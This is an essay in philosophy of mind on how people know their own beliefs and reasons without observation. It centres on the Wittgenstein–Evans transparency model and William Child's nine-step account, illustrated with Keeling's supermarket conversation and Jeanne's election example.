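# Knowing One's Own Beliefs and Reasons Without Observation: The Wittgenstein–Evans Model and Its Limits

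## What is special about knowing what you believe and why?

In philosophy, self-knowledge usually means knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, thoughts, desires and beliefs. The view that such knowledge differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world goes back at least to Descartes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), though philosophers disagree about what the difference is. One answer is the Wittgenstein–Evans model, named after Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gareth Evans, in which a person finds out whether she believes something by considering whether it is true, without looking inward. In 2003 the philosopher William Child extended the model from people's beliefs to their reasons for holding them.

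*Knowing Our Reasons* (Keeling, 2018) starts with a conversation in a supermarket. Sophie Keeling and her friend Lizzy are talking about the weekend, and Lizzy asks what Keeling believes the weather will be like. Keeling answers at once that it will be sunny. Lizzy knows that the forecast is for rain, so she asks why. Keeling replies that the clouds look fine at the moment. When Lizzy tells her about the forecast, Keeling stops reaching for the sunblock.

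By the end, both women know what Keeling believed and why, but Lizzy had to listen to her friend and watch what she did, and Keeling did neither. Keeling could have reasoned that she was picking up sunblock and had invited people to a barbecue, and that only someone who expects sun does these things, but that would have been a strange way to answer Lizzy's question. Lizzy doubted whether it would be sunny but never doubted that Keeling thought so. When Keeling heard about the forecast, she simply changed her mind, while Lizzy could change Keeling's mind only by giving her evidence.

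Other facts about oneself have to be learned by observation. Keeling needs a tape measure to learn her height, as anyone else would, and she would have to notice things like how quickly she leaves parties to learn that she is shy.

### Beliefs, judgements and authority

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than people do in conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes it as roughly the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. This need not involve doubt or long reflection, so people's belief that they have heads counts. Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude because it is a mental state directed at a proposition, which is whatever a sentence expresses. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition, as when one person hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life and another doubts it.

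A judgement, by contrast, is an event that happens when someone settles a question. The belief it expresses may last for decades, mostly without the person thinking about it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. While she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, the belief may be at the front of her mind, and researchers then call it occurrent. The rest of the time it is a standing or dispositional belief. On a common view, such a belief consists at least partly in tendencies to reason, act and react in certain ways. Someone who believes that there is lemonade in the fridge will tend to go there when she wants lemonade, and will be surprised if the fridge is empty. Keeling holds that a person might believe something without being prepared to judge it, so a method that detects a judgement at one moment may miss a belief that someone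 has held for years.

When Keeling says or thinks that she believes it will be sunny, she makes a self-ascription: she attributes an attitude to herself. In conversation she would more likely say just "it will be sunny", since "I believe" makes her sound hesitant. She points out that the shorter sentence still reports her belief. Crispin Wright's *Self Knowledge the Wittgensteinian Legacy* (2000) calls self-ascriptions "avowals" when they are authoritative and do not rest on inference, and treats explaining them as the basic philosophical problem of self-knowledge. Wright observes that in such cases we know ourselves best and also know ourselves in a different way.

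A person has "privileged access" to her own states if her way of knowing them is more secure than anyone else's, different in kind, or both. Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, describes the underlying intuition that self-knowledge is somehow more direct and less prone to error than other knowledge, and warns that both notions need sharpening. This access does not extend to the whole mind. *The nature and reach of privileged access* excludes facts about which unconscious states a person has.

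Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, defines first-person authority roughly as being owed special deference by others when ascribing current mental states to oneself. If someone says that she believes it is raining, the reply "no, you don't" is normally out of place, whereas "no, it isn't" may be fine. Some philosophers, following a line of thought often attributed to Wittgenstein, treat this as a rule of our language and explain it no further. An earlier edition (2015) of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* asks what could justify the practice, if not the assumption that speakers are well placed to know their own minds.

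First-person authority does not require infallibility, because a presumption in a speaker's favour can hold in general and still fail in a particular case. Someone is infallible about a mental state if they cannot be wrong about being in it, and almost nobody now claims this for all mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate trusts him, so she believes this and sincerely says so, but he is mistaken and she in fact trusts her mother. Because Kate relied on someone else's word, the example leaves open whether people might be infallible when they judge their own states in the first-personal way. Wright argues against this too, on the grounds that anyone who applies a concept must be able to misapply it, so error must be possible wherever a self-ascription amounts to substantial knowledge.

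### Three kinds of reason

Someone who asks "Why do you believe that?" can be asking for different things, because the word "reason" has several uses. A person's motivating reason is the consideration for which they actually hold a belief. Keeling believes that it will be sunny, and her motivating reason is that the sky looks clear.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or an action, whether or not the person has noticed it. As Keeling uses the term, the forecast was a normative reason to expect rain even before Lizzy mentioned it, though some philosophers count only considerations within the person's own perspective. The clear sky was Keeling's motivating reason for expecting a sunny weekend, but it was perhaps not much of a normative reason, since clouds come and go quickly.

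She also forgot to check the forecast that morning, which helps explain why she believed that it would be sunny. But her forgetting doesn't count in favour of sunshine, and she did not base her belief on it, so it is a merely explanatory reason. Keeling also counts the workings of the believer's light receptors as merely explanatory. Keeling takes motivating reasons to be causes too, but of a particular sort, since citing one makes it intelligible that the person would hold that belief.

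The same consideration can be both normative and motivating, and when it is, someone believes or acts for a good reason. Motivating reasons are mostly not about the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates this with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. As he deliberates, he considers what she has done, not whether he believes it. The fact that he believes it explains the killing, but from his point of view, what moves him is the infidelity itself, even though she was faithful. Donald Davidson and others identified motivating reasons with mental states such as beliefs and desires, which is now a minority view. If the majority is right, a person's reasons are typically things she takes to be true of the world, so it is at least plausible that she could find them by considering the world.

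### Three accounts that Child rejects

Child finds three other accounts of how people know their own attitudes unsatisfactory. According to the first, people know their attitudes by how they feel; according to the second, they infer them from their own behaviour; and according to the third, a reliable inner mechanism gives them beliefs about their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys current accounts related to all three, and other philosophers' objections to them.

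The appeal to feeling is natural because it works well for sensations. There seems to be no gap between how a pain feels and what it is, so attending to the feeling is enough. But a sleeping person still believes that Cardiff is the capital of Wales, and presumably this belief feels like nothing. Even when a thought is conscious, its feel may not settle which attitude it belongs to. Annalisa Coliva argues that the thought "things will look up" could be a judgement or a wish, and that the experience of thinking it doesn't indicate which. Conor McHugh replies that judging has a feel of its own, present in the cases where ordinary self-knowledge is possible.

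If McHugh is right, someone can tell from the feeling that she is judging something now. But a standing belief also involves how she would act later and what would surprise her, and it is hard to see how a present feeling could reveal that. Paul Boghossian has raised much the same difficulty for inner observation in general. Feelings look even less promising as a guide to reasons. Keeling may have felt confident about the weekend, but it is unclear what it would be like to feel that she was confident because of the clouds.

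On the behavioural account, people learn about their own attitudes much as they learn about anyone else's, by inferring them from what they do. Gilbert Ryle defended a view of this kind in 1949, holding that each of us knows himself better than others do mainly because he is always around to watch. Encyclopedia.com's *Self Knowledge* repeats an old joke in which one behaviourist meets another on the street and says, "You feel fine. How do I feel?" The objection behind the joke is that other people often see our behaviour better than we do, so if behaviour were the evidence, they should often be the authorities on what we believe. Yet Lizzy had to ask Keeling, even though she could see Keeling reaching for the sunblock at least as well as Keeling could.

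Later versions are harder to dismiss because Peter Carruthers and Krista Lawlor allow inner speech and other private experience as evidence, which gives each person evidence that nobody else has. Lawlor describes Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". Katherine doesn't yet know whether this is a real longing or an idle daydream. She imagines a newborn in her arms, notices that this makes her happy, and infers that she wants another child. This account of Katherine is convincing, and people surely do learn about some of their desires this way. But it fits Keeling in the supermarket badly, since she had her answer ready and was not puzzling over any clue.

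Richard Moran objects that someone who has to interpret herself to learn what she thinks is alienated from her own attitudes. She would be treating her belief about the weather as a fact about her psychology, when it ought to be her view of the weather. His objection is to interpretation by the person herself, and it leaves open how the underlying processing works. Keeling argues that at that lower level, self-knowledge does resemble knowledge of other people.

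The inner mechanism works without evidence. Suppose the brain contains a process that takes a person's beliefs as input and produces beliefs about those beliefs as output. David Armstrong called it a "self-scanning process". In versions by Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, and by Alvin Goldman, it reuses the content of the original state, so it takes the belief that it will be sunny and produces the belief that one believes it will be sunny. If the process is reliable, its results count as knowledge, at least for philosophers who think reliability is enough, even if the person knows nothing about how it works. One attraction of this account is that it explains why Keeling can answer straight away and why Lizzy can't answer for her, since the scanner covers only one mind. Another is that it allows a single theory of knowledge to cover minds and everything else.

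But the scanner only happens to be restricted to one mind. Armstrong accepted that a scanner could in principle give someone direct awareness of another person's mental states. If Keeling had such a link to Lizzy, she would learn, reliably and without inference, that Lizzy expects rain, and she could still think that Lizzy was wrong. She can't treat her own belief this way. When she finds that she believes it will be sunny this weekend, she finds that she has taken a position on the weather, which she has to give up if the evidence goes against it. The scanning mechanism alone doesn't explain this difference between her own belief and Lizzy's.

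Sydney Shoemaker has a related objection. If self-knowledge depended on a scanner, a perfectly rational person could lack one and so be "self-blind". She might judge that it is snowing but that she doesn't believe it is, or watch herself take aspirin without grasping that she was in pain. Shoemaker thinks no rational creature with ordinary mental states and the relevant concepts could be like this. Amy Kind answers that, even if he is right, this shows only that rational creatures can know their own minds, not how they do it, and they might do it by inner sense. Kind's reply seems fair, but it does not meet Christopher Peacocke's further worry that self-knowledge involves reasons the thinker can herself appreciate. If the belief that she expects sun merely turned up in Keeling's head, it would strike her as a hunch, however reliable it was, and it would have no link to the clouds.

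That link is a separate piece of knowledge. Keeling's *The transparency method and knowing our reasons* (2019) distinguishes knowing that one believes something from knowing one's motivating reason for believing it. Most of the debate has been about knowing what one believes. Keeling's *Believing for a Reason is (at Least) Nearly Self-Intimating* (2024) reports a common assumption about knowing one's reasons, that people know why they hold their beliefs in much the same way as they know why others hold theirs. Experiments in which people misreport their reasons give that assumption some support, but the conversation in the supermarket counts against it. We therefore need to explain both how a person knows what she believes and how she knows why she believes it.

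## How does answering a question about the world tell you what you believe?

A teacher examining a pupil usually knows the answers already. If she asks for the capital of Peru and he says "Lima", she learns something only about him. Wittgenstein mentions this kind of case in *Philosophical Investigations* (pp. 190–1) to show that a report can inform us about the person who makes it. He compares it to measuring an object to test the ruler. Although the pupil was thinking only about Peru, his answer also puts him in a position to say what he believes about it.

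In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans writes that if someone asks him whether he thinks there is going to be a third world war, he must attend to exactly the same things as if the question had been whether there will be one. He would think about alliances and weapons, say, and not about his own mood or what he told a friend last week. When we ascribe beliefs to ourselves, according to Evans, our eyes are "so to speak, or occasionally literally, directed outward". They are literally directed outward when, for example, someone looks out of the window to answer whether she thinks it is raining.

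Evans also says, as a general formula, that he finds out whether he believes any proposition p by using whatever procedure he has for finding out whether p. He says little more about it, but philosophers have developed a family of "transparency accounts" over the last two decades. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) traces these accounts to a handful of "admittedly cryptic" passages in his book.

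Roy Edgley had described the same feature in 1969 and called one's own present thinking "transparent", as Moran points out in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Edgley said that he could not distinguish the question "Do I think that p?" from the question "Is it the case that p?". Moran thinks this goes too far. Anyone who has the concept of belief knows that her expecting a war is different from there being one, since she knows her own beliefs can be wrong. On Moran's version, the two questions remain different, but a person answers both by considering the same reasons. His version is better, because someone who couldn't tell the questions apart would not learn anything about herself by answering them.

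Evans's "must" is also too strong. Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020) point out in *Eyes Directed Outwards* that someone could reply that she has never thought about a third world war and has no view, and she could know this without considering the state of the world. They suggest that Evans's claim sounds right because in ordinary conversation nobody takes the question to be about psychology. People who ask what you think about a war usually want to talk about the war. This leaves the weaker claim that a person *can* settle a question about her own mind by settling a question about the world, which is all the model requires.

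### Child's three steps

Child sets out the procedure using the question of where Oscar Wilde died. Someone who wants to know what she believes about this does the following:

1. She asks herself where Wilde died.
2. She answers that he died in Paris.
3. She puts "I believe that" in front of the answer, which gives "I believe that Wilde died in Paris".

She can reach the answer in any way. She may remember it, or she may remember that Wilde's grave is in Père Lachaise and infer the answer from that. Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, gives a slightly different version of Evans's procedure, which starts from a yes-or-no question. The person answers whether p and, if the answer is yes, says "I believe that p". Child's question is more open, and the person has to supply the proposition herself. Moran also thinks it is more natural to ask "What do I think about X?"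 If she has no idea where Wilde died, she has no answer to put "I believe that" in front of.

Someone could add the prefix "I believe that" without learning anything about himself. Suppose a child's parents have taught him to say it before everything he asserts. He would say "I believe that it is raining" exactly when he took it to be raining, so on the ordinary meaning of the words he would nearly always be right. But the prefix might mean nothing to him. Adults also use some psychological words without meaning them literally. Moran's example is "I'm afraid I'll have to ask you to leave now", which nobody takes as a confession of fear.

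The child lacks the concept of belief. Evans required that a person who says "I believe that p" understand that other people can have beliefs too. She has to know what it would be for her sister to believe that Wilde died in London. She also has to understand that a belief can be false, and that someone's having it is a separate fact from whatever the belief is about. The truth of Moran's example, "My wife thinks I'm in Oslo", depends on the wife's beliefs and not on where her husband is. Someone who understands all this and says "I believe that Wilde died in Paris" is saying about herself just what her sister could say about her. So a person must know more about belief than how to follow the procedure. The procedure lets her apply to herself, without evidence, a concept that she applies to other people on the evidence of what they say and do.

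Wittgenstein might not have accepted this account. Coliva, in *Wittgenstein, self-knowledge and nature*, reads him as holding that many self-ascriptions don't report a state of mind. Adults teach a child who has hurt himself to say "I am in pain" where he would once have cried, and the sentence then expresses the pain just as the cry did. Wright argues that Wittgenstein rejected inner observation and put nothing in its place, because he thought the demand for an explanation was a mistake. If either is right, the Wittgenstein–Evans model is a theory that later philosophers built with the help of Wittgenstein's remarks, not his own.

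Still, Wittgenstein thought that "I believe" can describe the speaker. Moran quotes Wittgenstein's example of someone ascribing a state to himself, "I believe any bad news very readily at present." Coliva agrees that Wittgenstein was careful not to treat every self-ascription as a mere expression.

### What Child claims for the procedure

Child claims that the model describes how a person reaches a self-ascription of belief and explains why such self-ascriptions are reliable. Child also claims that the model treats the belief as independent of the self-ascription and allows the self-ascription to be wrong.

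Philosophers who treat first-person authority simply as a rule of our language do not describe how a person arrives at a statement of what she believes. On Child's account, a person who says what she believes about Wilde's death does so by thinking about Wilde. She doesn't have to recognise a feeling or interpret her own behaviour, and nothing in her brain has to scan her beliefs. Shimamura counts this as an advantage of Evans's account because, other things being equal, we should prefer a theory that does not add a special faculty for introspection.

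The procedure is reliable because someone who sincerely answers that Wilde died in Paris usually believes that he did. Shimamura suggests that answering the question and having the belief exercise basically the same ability. The answer doesn't have to be correct. Someone who sincerely said that Wilde died in London would be wrong about Wilde but right that she believed he died there. This shared ability also explains why the procedure works only for oneself, since each person's answer shows what that person believes. Whether a person gains knowledge this way is a further question, because the place of Wilde's death is hardly evidence about anyone's mind.

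Wright observes that a person's colour vision may be so poor that others stop trusting what she says about colours, but that nobody could be sincere, understand her own words and still be wrong all the time about what she believes, hopes and fears. The procedure helps to explain why this is so for belief. To be wrong all the time, she would have to answer one question after another about the world without believing her answers, and we would soon stop thinking of them as sincere.

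A person may have believed since school that Wilde died in Paris. Answering the question of where he died then brings out a belief she would have had anyway. Constitutivists deny that, in the central cases, a person's authority about her beliefs comes from any special way of finding out about a separate state. In Coliva's version, it is true a priori that a person's statements about her own beliefs are authoritative under suitable conditions. Child keeps the more ordinary picture, in which the belief and the person's statement about it are separate.

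If sincerely answering that p and believing that p are two things, a person can do one without the other. According to Shimamura, Brie Gertler and Sarah Paul have both warned that a person may sincerely answer that p yet have no tendency to act accordingly later, so that she may not count as believing it. The procedure would then credit her with a belief she does not have. Self-deception might produce such cases. Shimamura replies that these mistakes are compatible with a person's authority as long as they remain exceptional. That seems right, but it makes her authority depend partly on how often people's later behaviour fails to match their answers.

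### Moore's paradox

In 1944 Wittgenstein heard G. E. Moore give a talk to the Cambridge Moral Sciences Club and wrote him an excited letter about it. McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Moore's Paradox*, describes the puzzle that excited him. It would be absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though this might well be true, since it often rains without people noticing. "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't" is just as absurd to say, and could also be true. Moran observes that everybody is in both situations all the time, because everybody is ignorant of some facts and mistaken about others.

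The absurdity arises only in the first person and the present tense. "It was raining, but I didn't believe it" and "It is raining, but she doesn't believe it" are not odd. Wittgenstein remarked that if there were a verb meaning "to believe falsely", nobody could meaningfully use it in the first person of the present indicative. Moran points out that the difficulty arises in private thought as well as in speech, for example if someone looks out of the window and thinks, "It is raining, but I don't believe it".

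Moran rejects one tempting solution, which he calls the Presentational View. It denies that "I believe" refers to the speaker's mind in these sentences and treats it as a guarded way of talking about the rain. Moore's sentence would then be a plain contradiction, equivalent to "It is raining, but it isn't." But the verb "believe" would have to stop describing people's minds in just one person and tense, and none of us could even think about what others are discussing when they discuss our beliefs.

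The procedure explains why Moore's sentence is absurd and lets "believe" keep its usual meaning. If someone considers whether it is raining and concludes that it is, adding the prefix gives her "I believe that it is raining". She could reach "I don't believe that it is raining" only if she had not concluded that it was raining, so she can't reach both parts of Moore's sentence by answering the question once. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* makes a similar suggestion in terms of knowledge. If judging that it is raining is closely connected with knowing that one believes it, then someone who then denies believing it may be contradicting something she has just learned. Not everyone thinks the absurdity needs this kind of explanation, so explaining it gives the model only moderate support.

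Better support comes from cases where people learn about their attitudes in some other way. Moran imagines someone who concludes that he must envy another man, although he sees nothing enviable about the man. Similarly, Kate, whose therapist told her that she distrusts her mother, might say, "My mother is perfectly trustworthy, but apparently I believe she isn't." This is uncomfortable to say, but we can make sense of it, because "apparently" signals that she is relying on her therapist. If Moore's sentence is absurd because people normally ascribe beliefs to themselves by considering the world, a sentence like it should sound less absurd when the speaker has clearly learned of the belief in another way.

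### Intentions, expectations and appearances

Wittgenstein's remarks suggest that a similar procedure works for intentions. In §588 of the *Investigations*, someone asks him how long he is staying, and he replies that he is going away tomorrow because his holidays are over. He does not describe his state of mind, but the other person now knows what he intends. In another remark, which Moran quotes, Wittgenstein says that when someone asks him whether he is going to do something, he considers the grounds for and against it. So a person can ask herself whether she is going to leave tomorrow, answer that she is, and turn this into "I intend to leave tomorrow".

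To know what she intends, a person has to answer a practical question about what to do. Predicting what she will do isn't enough, because someone who knows her own habits may conclude that she is going to oversleep tomorrow without intending to. Moran explains that a person who is unsure what she intends has usually not made up her mind, and that she resolves the uncertainty by deciding. Facts about train times may matter to her, but once she has all the facts she still has to decide. This is why it would be strange to ask her what evidence she has that she intends to leave.

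Conlan and colleagues doubt that the transparency method extends to intentions. They ask what fact about the non-mental world could correspond to "I intend to do this". This is a serious question for the philosopher Alex Byrne, who holds that people infer all their mental states from facts about the world. But if the answer to "Am I going to leave?" is a decision, the method doesn't need such a fact. Deciding to leave amounts to intending to leave, much as answering that Wilde died in Paris amounts to believing it.

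This method is harder to extend to desires. Byrne says that when a companion asks whether he would like to go to the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street, he weighs the reasons for going to each. Moran also thinks that people can learn what they want by asking what is desirable, at least where the desire depends on their judgement. Shimamura objects that judging something desirable does not draw on the same ability as wanting it. Someone may judge that fruit would be the better choice and still want cheesecake. The extension seems safest where answering the question is already a way of having the attitude.

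A simple expectation fits the model because it is a belief about the future. A host who wants to know when she expects her guest only has to consider when he will arrive. Wittgenstein's example in §586, the exclamation "I'm longing to see him!", is more complicated. It can itself be an act of expecting, but someone can also say it after observing herself, meaning that she still longs to see him after all that has happened. Wittgenstein says that what matters is what led up to the words.

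The model doesn't apply to people who learn what they want by interpreting their own reactions, as Katherine did beside the crib. Jane Austen's Emma, whom Wright discusses, does the same when she notices how upset she is that Harriet loves Mr Knightley and realises she wants him to marry nobody but herself.

Evans proposed a separate procedure for perception, which Conlan and colleagues describe. The person does what she would do to judge how things are around her at that moment, but leaves out anything she knows from elsewhere. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. If she has measured them, she believes they are equal. To say how they look, she ignores the measurement and judges only by what she sees, so she concludes "It seems to me that one is longer". She is still attending to the lines, not to her experience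 of them.

### What someone used to believe

The procedure doesn't work for past attitudes. After Lizzy told her about the forecast, Keeling no longer believed that the weekend would be sunny. If Lizzy had then asked what she had believed five minutes earlier, Keeling would have had to remember what she had thought, because considering the weather again would have led her to conclude that it was going to rain. Even if she had not changed her mind, thinking about the weather would have told her only what she believed at the time of the question. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* raises this as a difficulty for treating the step from "p" to "I believe that p" as an inference, since people can normally use the same pattern of inference for other times and other people.

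Child (2006) discusses past attitudes separately, in *Memory, Expression, and Past-Tense Self-Knowledge*, and defends realism about them. On a realist view, what a person says now doesn't settle what she believed then, so Keeling believed in the supermarket that it would be sunny, whatever she may say about it next year. In one remark, Wittgenstein calls self-ascriptions of past attitudes a kind of "response" and the practice of reporting them "the primary thing", but Child argues that Wittgenstein gives us no reason to reject realism. The restriction to present attitudes also matters for knowledge of reasons, since people often ask why someone did something only after she has done it.

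## How does judging what is a good reason tell you what your own reason is?

Child's example is Jeanne, who believes that the Socialists will win the presidency, and whose reason is that they won Paris. If a friend asks why she expects them to win, she can answer at once, without recalling how she came to her view or noticing which facts she brings up when she argues about politics. Her answer is about an election in Paris, but it also tells her friend something about her. Suppose her brother expects a Socialist president too, but only because of the opinion polls. The result in Paris is the same for both of them, but only Jeanne bases her belief on it.

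Child proposes that Jeanne learns her reason much as she learns what she believes, by answering a question about the world. This time the question is what reason there is to expect a Socialist victory.

### Jeanne and the Socialists

Child's account can be set out in nine steps. The first six describe how Jeanne comes to state her reason, and the last three explain why her statement is usually true.

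1. Jeanne asks herself who will win the presidency.
2. She answers that the Socialists will win.
3. She puts "I believe that" in front of the answer, which gives "I believe that the Socialists will win".
4. She asks herself what reason there is to believe that the Socialists will win.
5. She answers that the reason is that they won Paris.
6. She turns this into a statement about herself: "My reason for believing that the Socialists will win is that they won Paris."
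7. If her answer was sincere, she believes that the Socialists won Paris and that this is a good reason to believe that they will win the presidency.
8. Because she believes that it is a good reason, she is disposed to infer from their winning Paris that they will win the presidency.
9. Her belief about the presidency therefore rests on her belief about Paris, and what she said about her reason is true.

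The opening three steps repeat the procedure from the Oscar Wilde example, and Jeanne can skip them if she already knows what she believes.

Jeanne next has to ask what reason there is to *believe* that the Socialists will win. "Why will the Socialists win?" can be a question about what will cause the victory, and a person's belief doesn't always rest on that. Someone who has read in the forecast that it will rain may have no idea why it will. Her reason for believing it is the forecast, which doesn't cause the rain.

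Two of the steps matter most. One is the move from "the reason is that they won Paris" to "my reason is that they won Paris". This takes Jeanne from a normative reason to a motivating one, though it looks like a small change of wording, much like adding "I believe that". Her brother could agree that the Paris result is a good reason to expect a Socialist president and still base his own belief on the polls.

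The other is the move from believing that something is a good reason to being disposed to infer from it. This disposition covers much more than what Jeanne says when her friend asks. If she heard that officials had miscounted the Paris vote, she would become less sure about the presidency. If she heard that a party abroad had just taken its country's capital, she might expect it to do well nationally. People who think that one thing supports another usually tend to reason this way. But Jeanne's opinion about what supports what is different from her tendency to reason accordingly, and critics of the account have looked for cases in which a person has one without the other.

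In her paper on self-intimation, Keeling distinguishes two conditions on believing something for a reason, and philosophers usually accept one or both. The "taking" condition requires that the person take the consideration to be a good reason for the belief. The causal condition requires that her accepting the consideration cause the belief in the right way. Kieran Setiya and Adam Leite have argued that taking something to be a good reason is enough. If they are right, Jeanne's judgement that the Paris result is a good reason is enough to make it her reason, and Child's last two steps add little. Keeling thinks both conditions are necessary. On her view, Jeanne needs some connection between judging the reason good and being moved by it, and the disposition to infer provides that connection.

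As with Wilde's death, Jeanne can be right about herself even if she is wrong about the world. A Socialist-led list did win Paris in 2001, but the Socialist presidential candidate, Lionel Jospin, lost in the first round in 2002.

### The 18.00 train

The procedure for actions begins with a practical question. A woman at work asks herself whether she is going to catch the 18.00 train. She decides that she is, and can say "I intend to catch the 18.00 train". She then asks what reason there is to catch it. She answers that it gets her home in time for dinner, and turns this into "My reason for catching the 18.00 train is that it gets me home in time for dinner."

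This is usually true for the same kind of reason as before. If she sincerely thinks that getting home for dinner is a good reason to catch the train, she will tend to act on it. If she learned that the 18.00 was running an hour late, she would look for another train or a bus.

Her answer is partly about herself, since it is her dinner and her home. Keeling discusses a similar case, in which she intends to go to a seminar, considers the reasons for going, and concludes that it will be interesting. She may take into account that she finds seminars interesting although other people don't, but she does so because this bears on whether the seminar is worth attending. She does not treat it as evidence of what is moving her, as she would if she looked through her diary to work out what usually gets her to seminars. Evans's description of looking outward is therefore less literally true of actions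 than of beliefs about the weather, though in both cases the person is considering what supports the belief or action.

### Wittgenstein's argument that reasons are not causes

Child developed this account to answer an argument in Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*, dictated in 1933–34. Wittgenstein says that a statement about what caused an action is a hypothesis, which is well founded if a number of experiences agree in showing that such actions regularly follow certain conditions. For example, someone who thinks that coffee keeps her awake needs several bad nights after drinking it to support her view, and she might find that street noise was the cause. But Wittgenstein writes that "no number of agreeing experiences is necessary" to know your reason for doing something, and that a statement of your reason is not a hypothesis.

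Wittgenstein gives the example of a person who paints a patch of colour after being told to paint a red one. Asked why he chose that colour, the person might reply that somebody once showed him a sample of it while saying "red", and that the colour has come to mind ever since when he hears the word. Wittgenstein says this answer gives a cause of what the person did, not a reason for it.

The argument can be put as follows:

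- A person can know her reasons without relying on a hypothesis.
- Nobody can know what causes something without relying on a hypothesis.
- So a person's reasons are not causes of what she believes or does.

Wittgenstein also rejects the idea that a reason is a cause the person is directly aware of, a cause "seen from the inside". He thinks this confusion arises because we use the same word, "why", to ask for reasons and for causes.

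Wittgenstein returns to the subject in §487 of the *Investigations*, where he considers the sentence "I am leaving the room because you tell me to". He asks whether it describes a connection between the order and the action, or makes the connection. He also asks whether the speaker could be asked how he knows that this is why he is leaving, and whether the answer would be that he feels it. If the sentence makes the connection, it may seem that there was no causal fact for the speaker to get right or wrong.

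Davidson gave a strong argument on the other side in 1963. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose a man has told the woman at work to leave the room, and it is also time for her to go to the station. She thinks both are good reasons to leave, and she leaves, but she may be leaving only because of the train. If so, something has to make it true that she left because of the train and not because of the order. Davidson says that her reason about the train caused her to leave and the order did not, and he challenged those who disagree to explain the "because" in some other way. This seems to me the best reason for wanting the causal condition, and I find it hard to see what someone who rejects that condition could put in its place.

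Child accepts that Jeanne knows her reason without a hypothesis, but he thinks the reason can still be a cause. The nine steps describe how she could have this knowledge. She considers elections and collects no evidence about what tends to produce her beliefs. Her answer is still a good guide to what her belief rests on, because the judgement that gives her the answer goes with a disposition to reason from one result to the other. She doesn't have to feel her belief about Paris producing her belief about the presidency, so Child is not treating her reason as a cause seen from the inside.

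Other people can still treat the connection between Jeanne's belief and her reason for it as a hypothesis. Her brother might suspect that she expects a Socialist president because of the Paris result, and test this by watching how she reacts to news of a recount. Jeanne can say whether that is her reason without observing her own reactions.

Child replies to the question in §487 that deliberating can create the reason a person then reports. Suppose Jeanne has only a vague expectation that the Socialists will win. Her friend asks why, and she considers for the first time whether the Paris result supports her expectation. It strikes her as a good reason, and from then on her belief rests on it. When she says "My reason is that they won Paris", she is right because of the thinking she has just done. If she had relied on the Paris result for months, the same words would have described a connection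 that already existed.

In both cases the connection can be causal. By settling that the Paris result is a good reason, Jeanne changes what she is disposed to infer and what would make her change her mind. Similarly, a person who decides to leave because of an order makes it true that the order moves her, and her decision then helps cause her to leave. Someone can both make a causal connection and describe it correctly, although Wittgenstein's question suggests that a statement of a reason must do one or the other. But she has to make the connection by thinking. If Jeanne merely said the words to impress her friend, her belief would rest on whatever it rested on before.

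Some philosophers who think that reasons are causes argue that we do not know our reasons directly. Keeling finds this argument in Gertler, who holds that people can learn about causes only by inference, and so have no special way of knowing why they hold their attitudes. Gertler takes an example from the psychologist Timothy Wilson, who gets up from the couch just after thinking how good a bowl of cereal with strawberries would taste. Even if the thought did make him get up, Gertler says, he would have to infer that it did. Wittgenstein shares the premise that causes are known only by inference, but he holds that we know our reasons directly and so concludes that they are not causes. Both arguments fail if people can know some causes without inference.

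Keeling argues that people can know their own reasons without inferring them, and draws on work about perception. According to Susanna Siegel, someone who watches Ellie cut a tray of brownies sees the cutting itself. She doesn't see a knife go in, then see two halves, and then work out that the knife caused the separation. Bence Nanay argues that people can also see that an ornament is fragile, even though their eyes respond to its shape and colour and they don't see what makes it fragile. In the same way, Keeling suggests, a person may know that something is her reason without being aware of what makes it her reason. The brain may do a lot of processing in each case, but the person does not infer anything.

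The comparison with brownies is limited, because Jeanne does not perceive one of her beliefs sustaining another. If Siegel is right, the brownie example still refutes the claim that people can learn about causes only by inference, but it doesn't explain how Jeanne learns about the causes of her own beliefs.

Keeling adds that a person must be prepared to treat her motivating reasons as good ones, but need not treat merely explanatory reasons that way. In an example from her later paper, Gael believes that a bridge is dangerous because he is afraid of heights. His fear may well cause his belief, but he need not regard it as a sign that the bridge is unsafe. If he considers what good reasons there are to think the bridge dangerous, he may mention rusty cables but not his fear. The procedure therefore gives Jeanne access only to those causes of her beliefs that she also regards as considerations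 in their favour.

### Original and present grounds

If Jeanne can create a reason by considering the question, her friend may learn nothing from her answer about how she first came to expect a Socialist victory. Perhaps her father predicted it at dinner last spring, and she believed him but forgot the conversation. In that case, her belief may now rest on the Paris result, even though that result played no part in how she formed it.

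In §479 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein distinguishes two meanings of the question "On what grounds do you believe this?" It may mean "From what are you deducing it now, or have you just deduced it?" or "What grounds can you give for it when you think it over?" A person can answer the second question even if she has never gone through the reasoning before. In the next remark, Wittgenstein says that one could restrict "grounds" to what someone said to himself before he arrived at his opinion. People would then have no grounds for a great many of their beliefs, since they rarely say anything to themselves before forming them.

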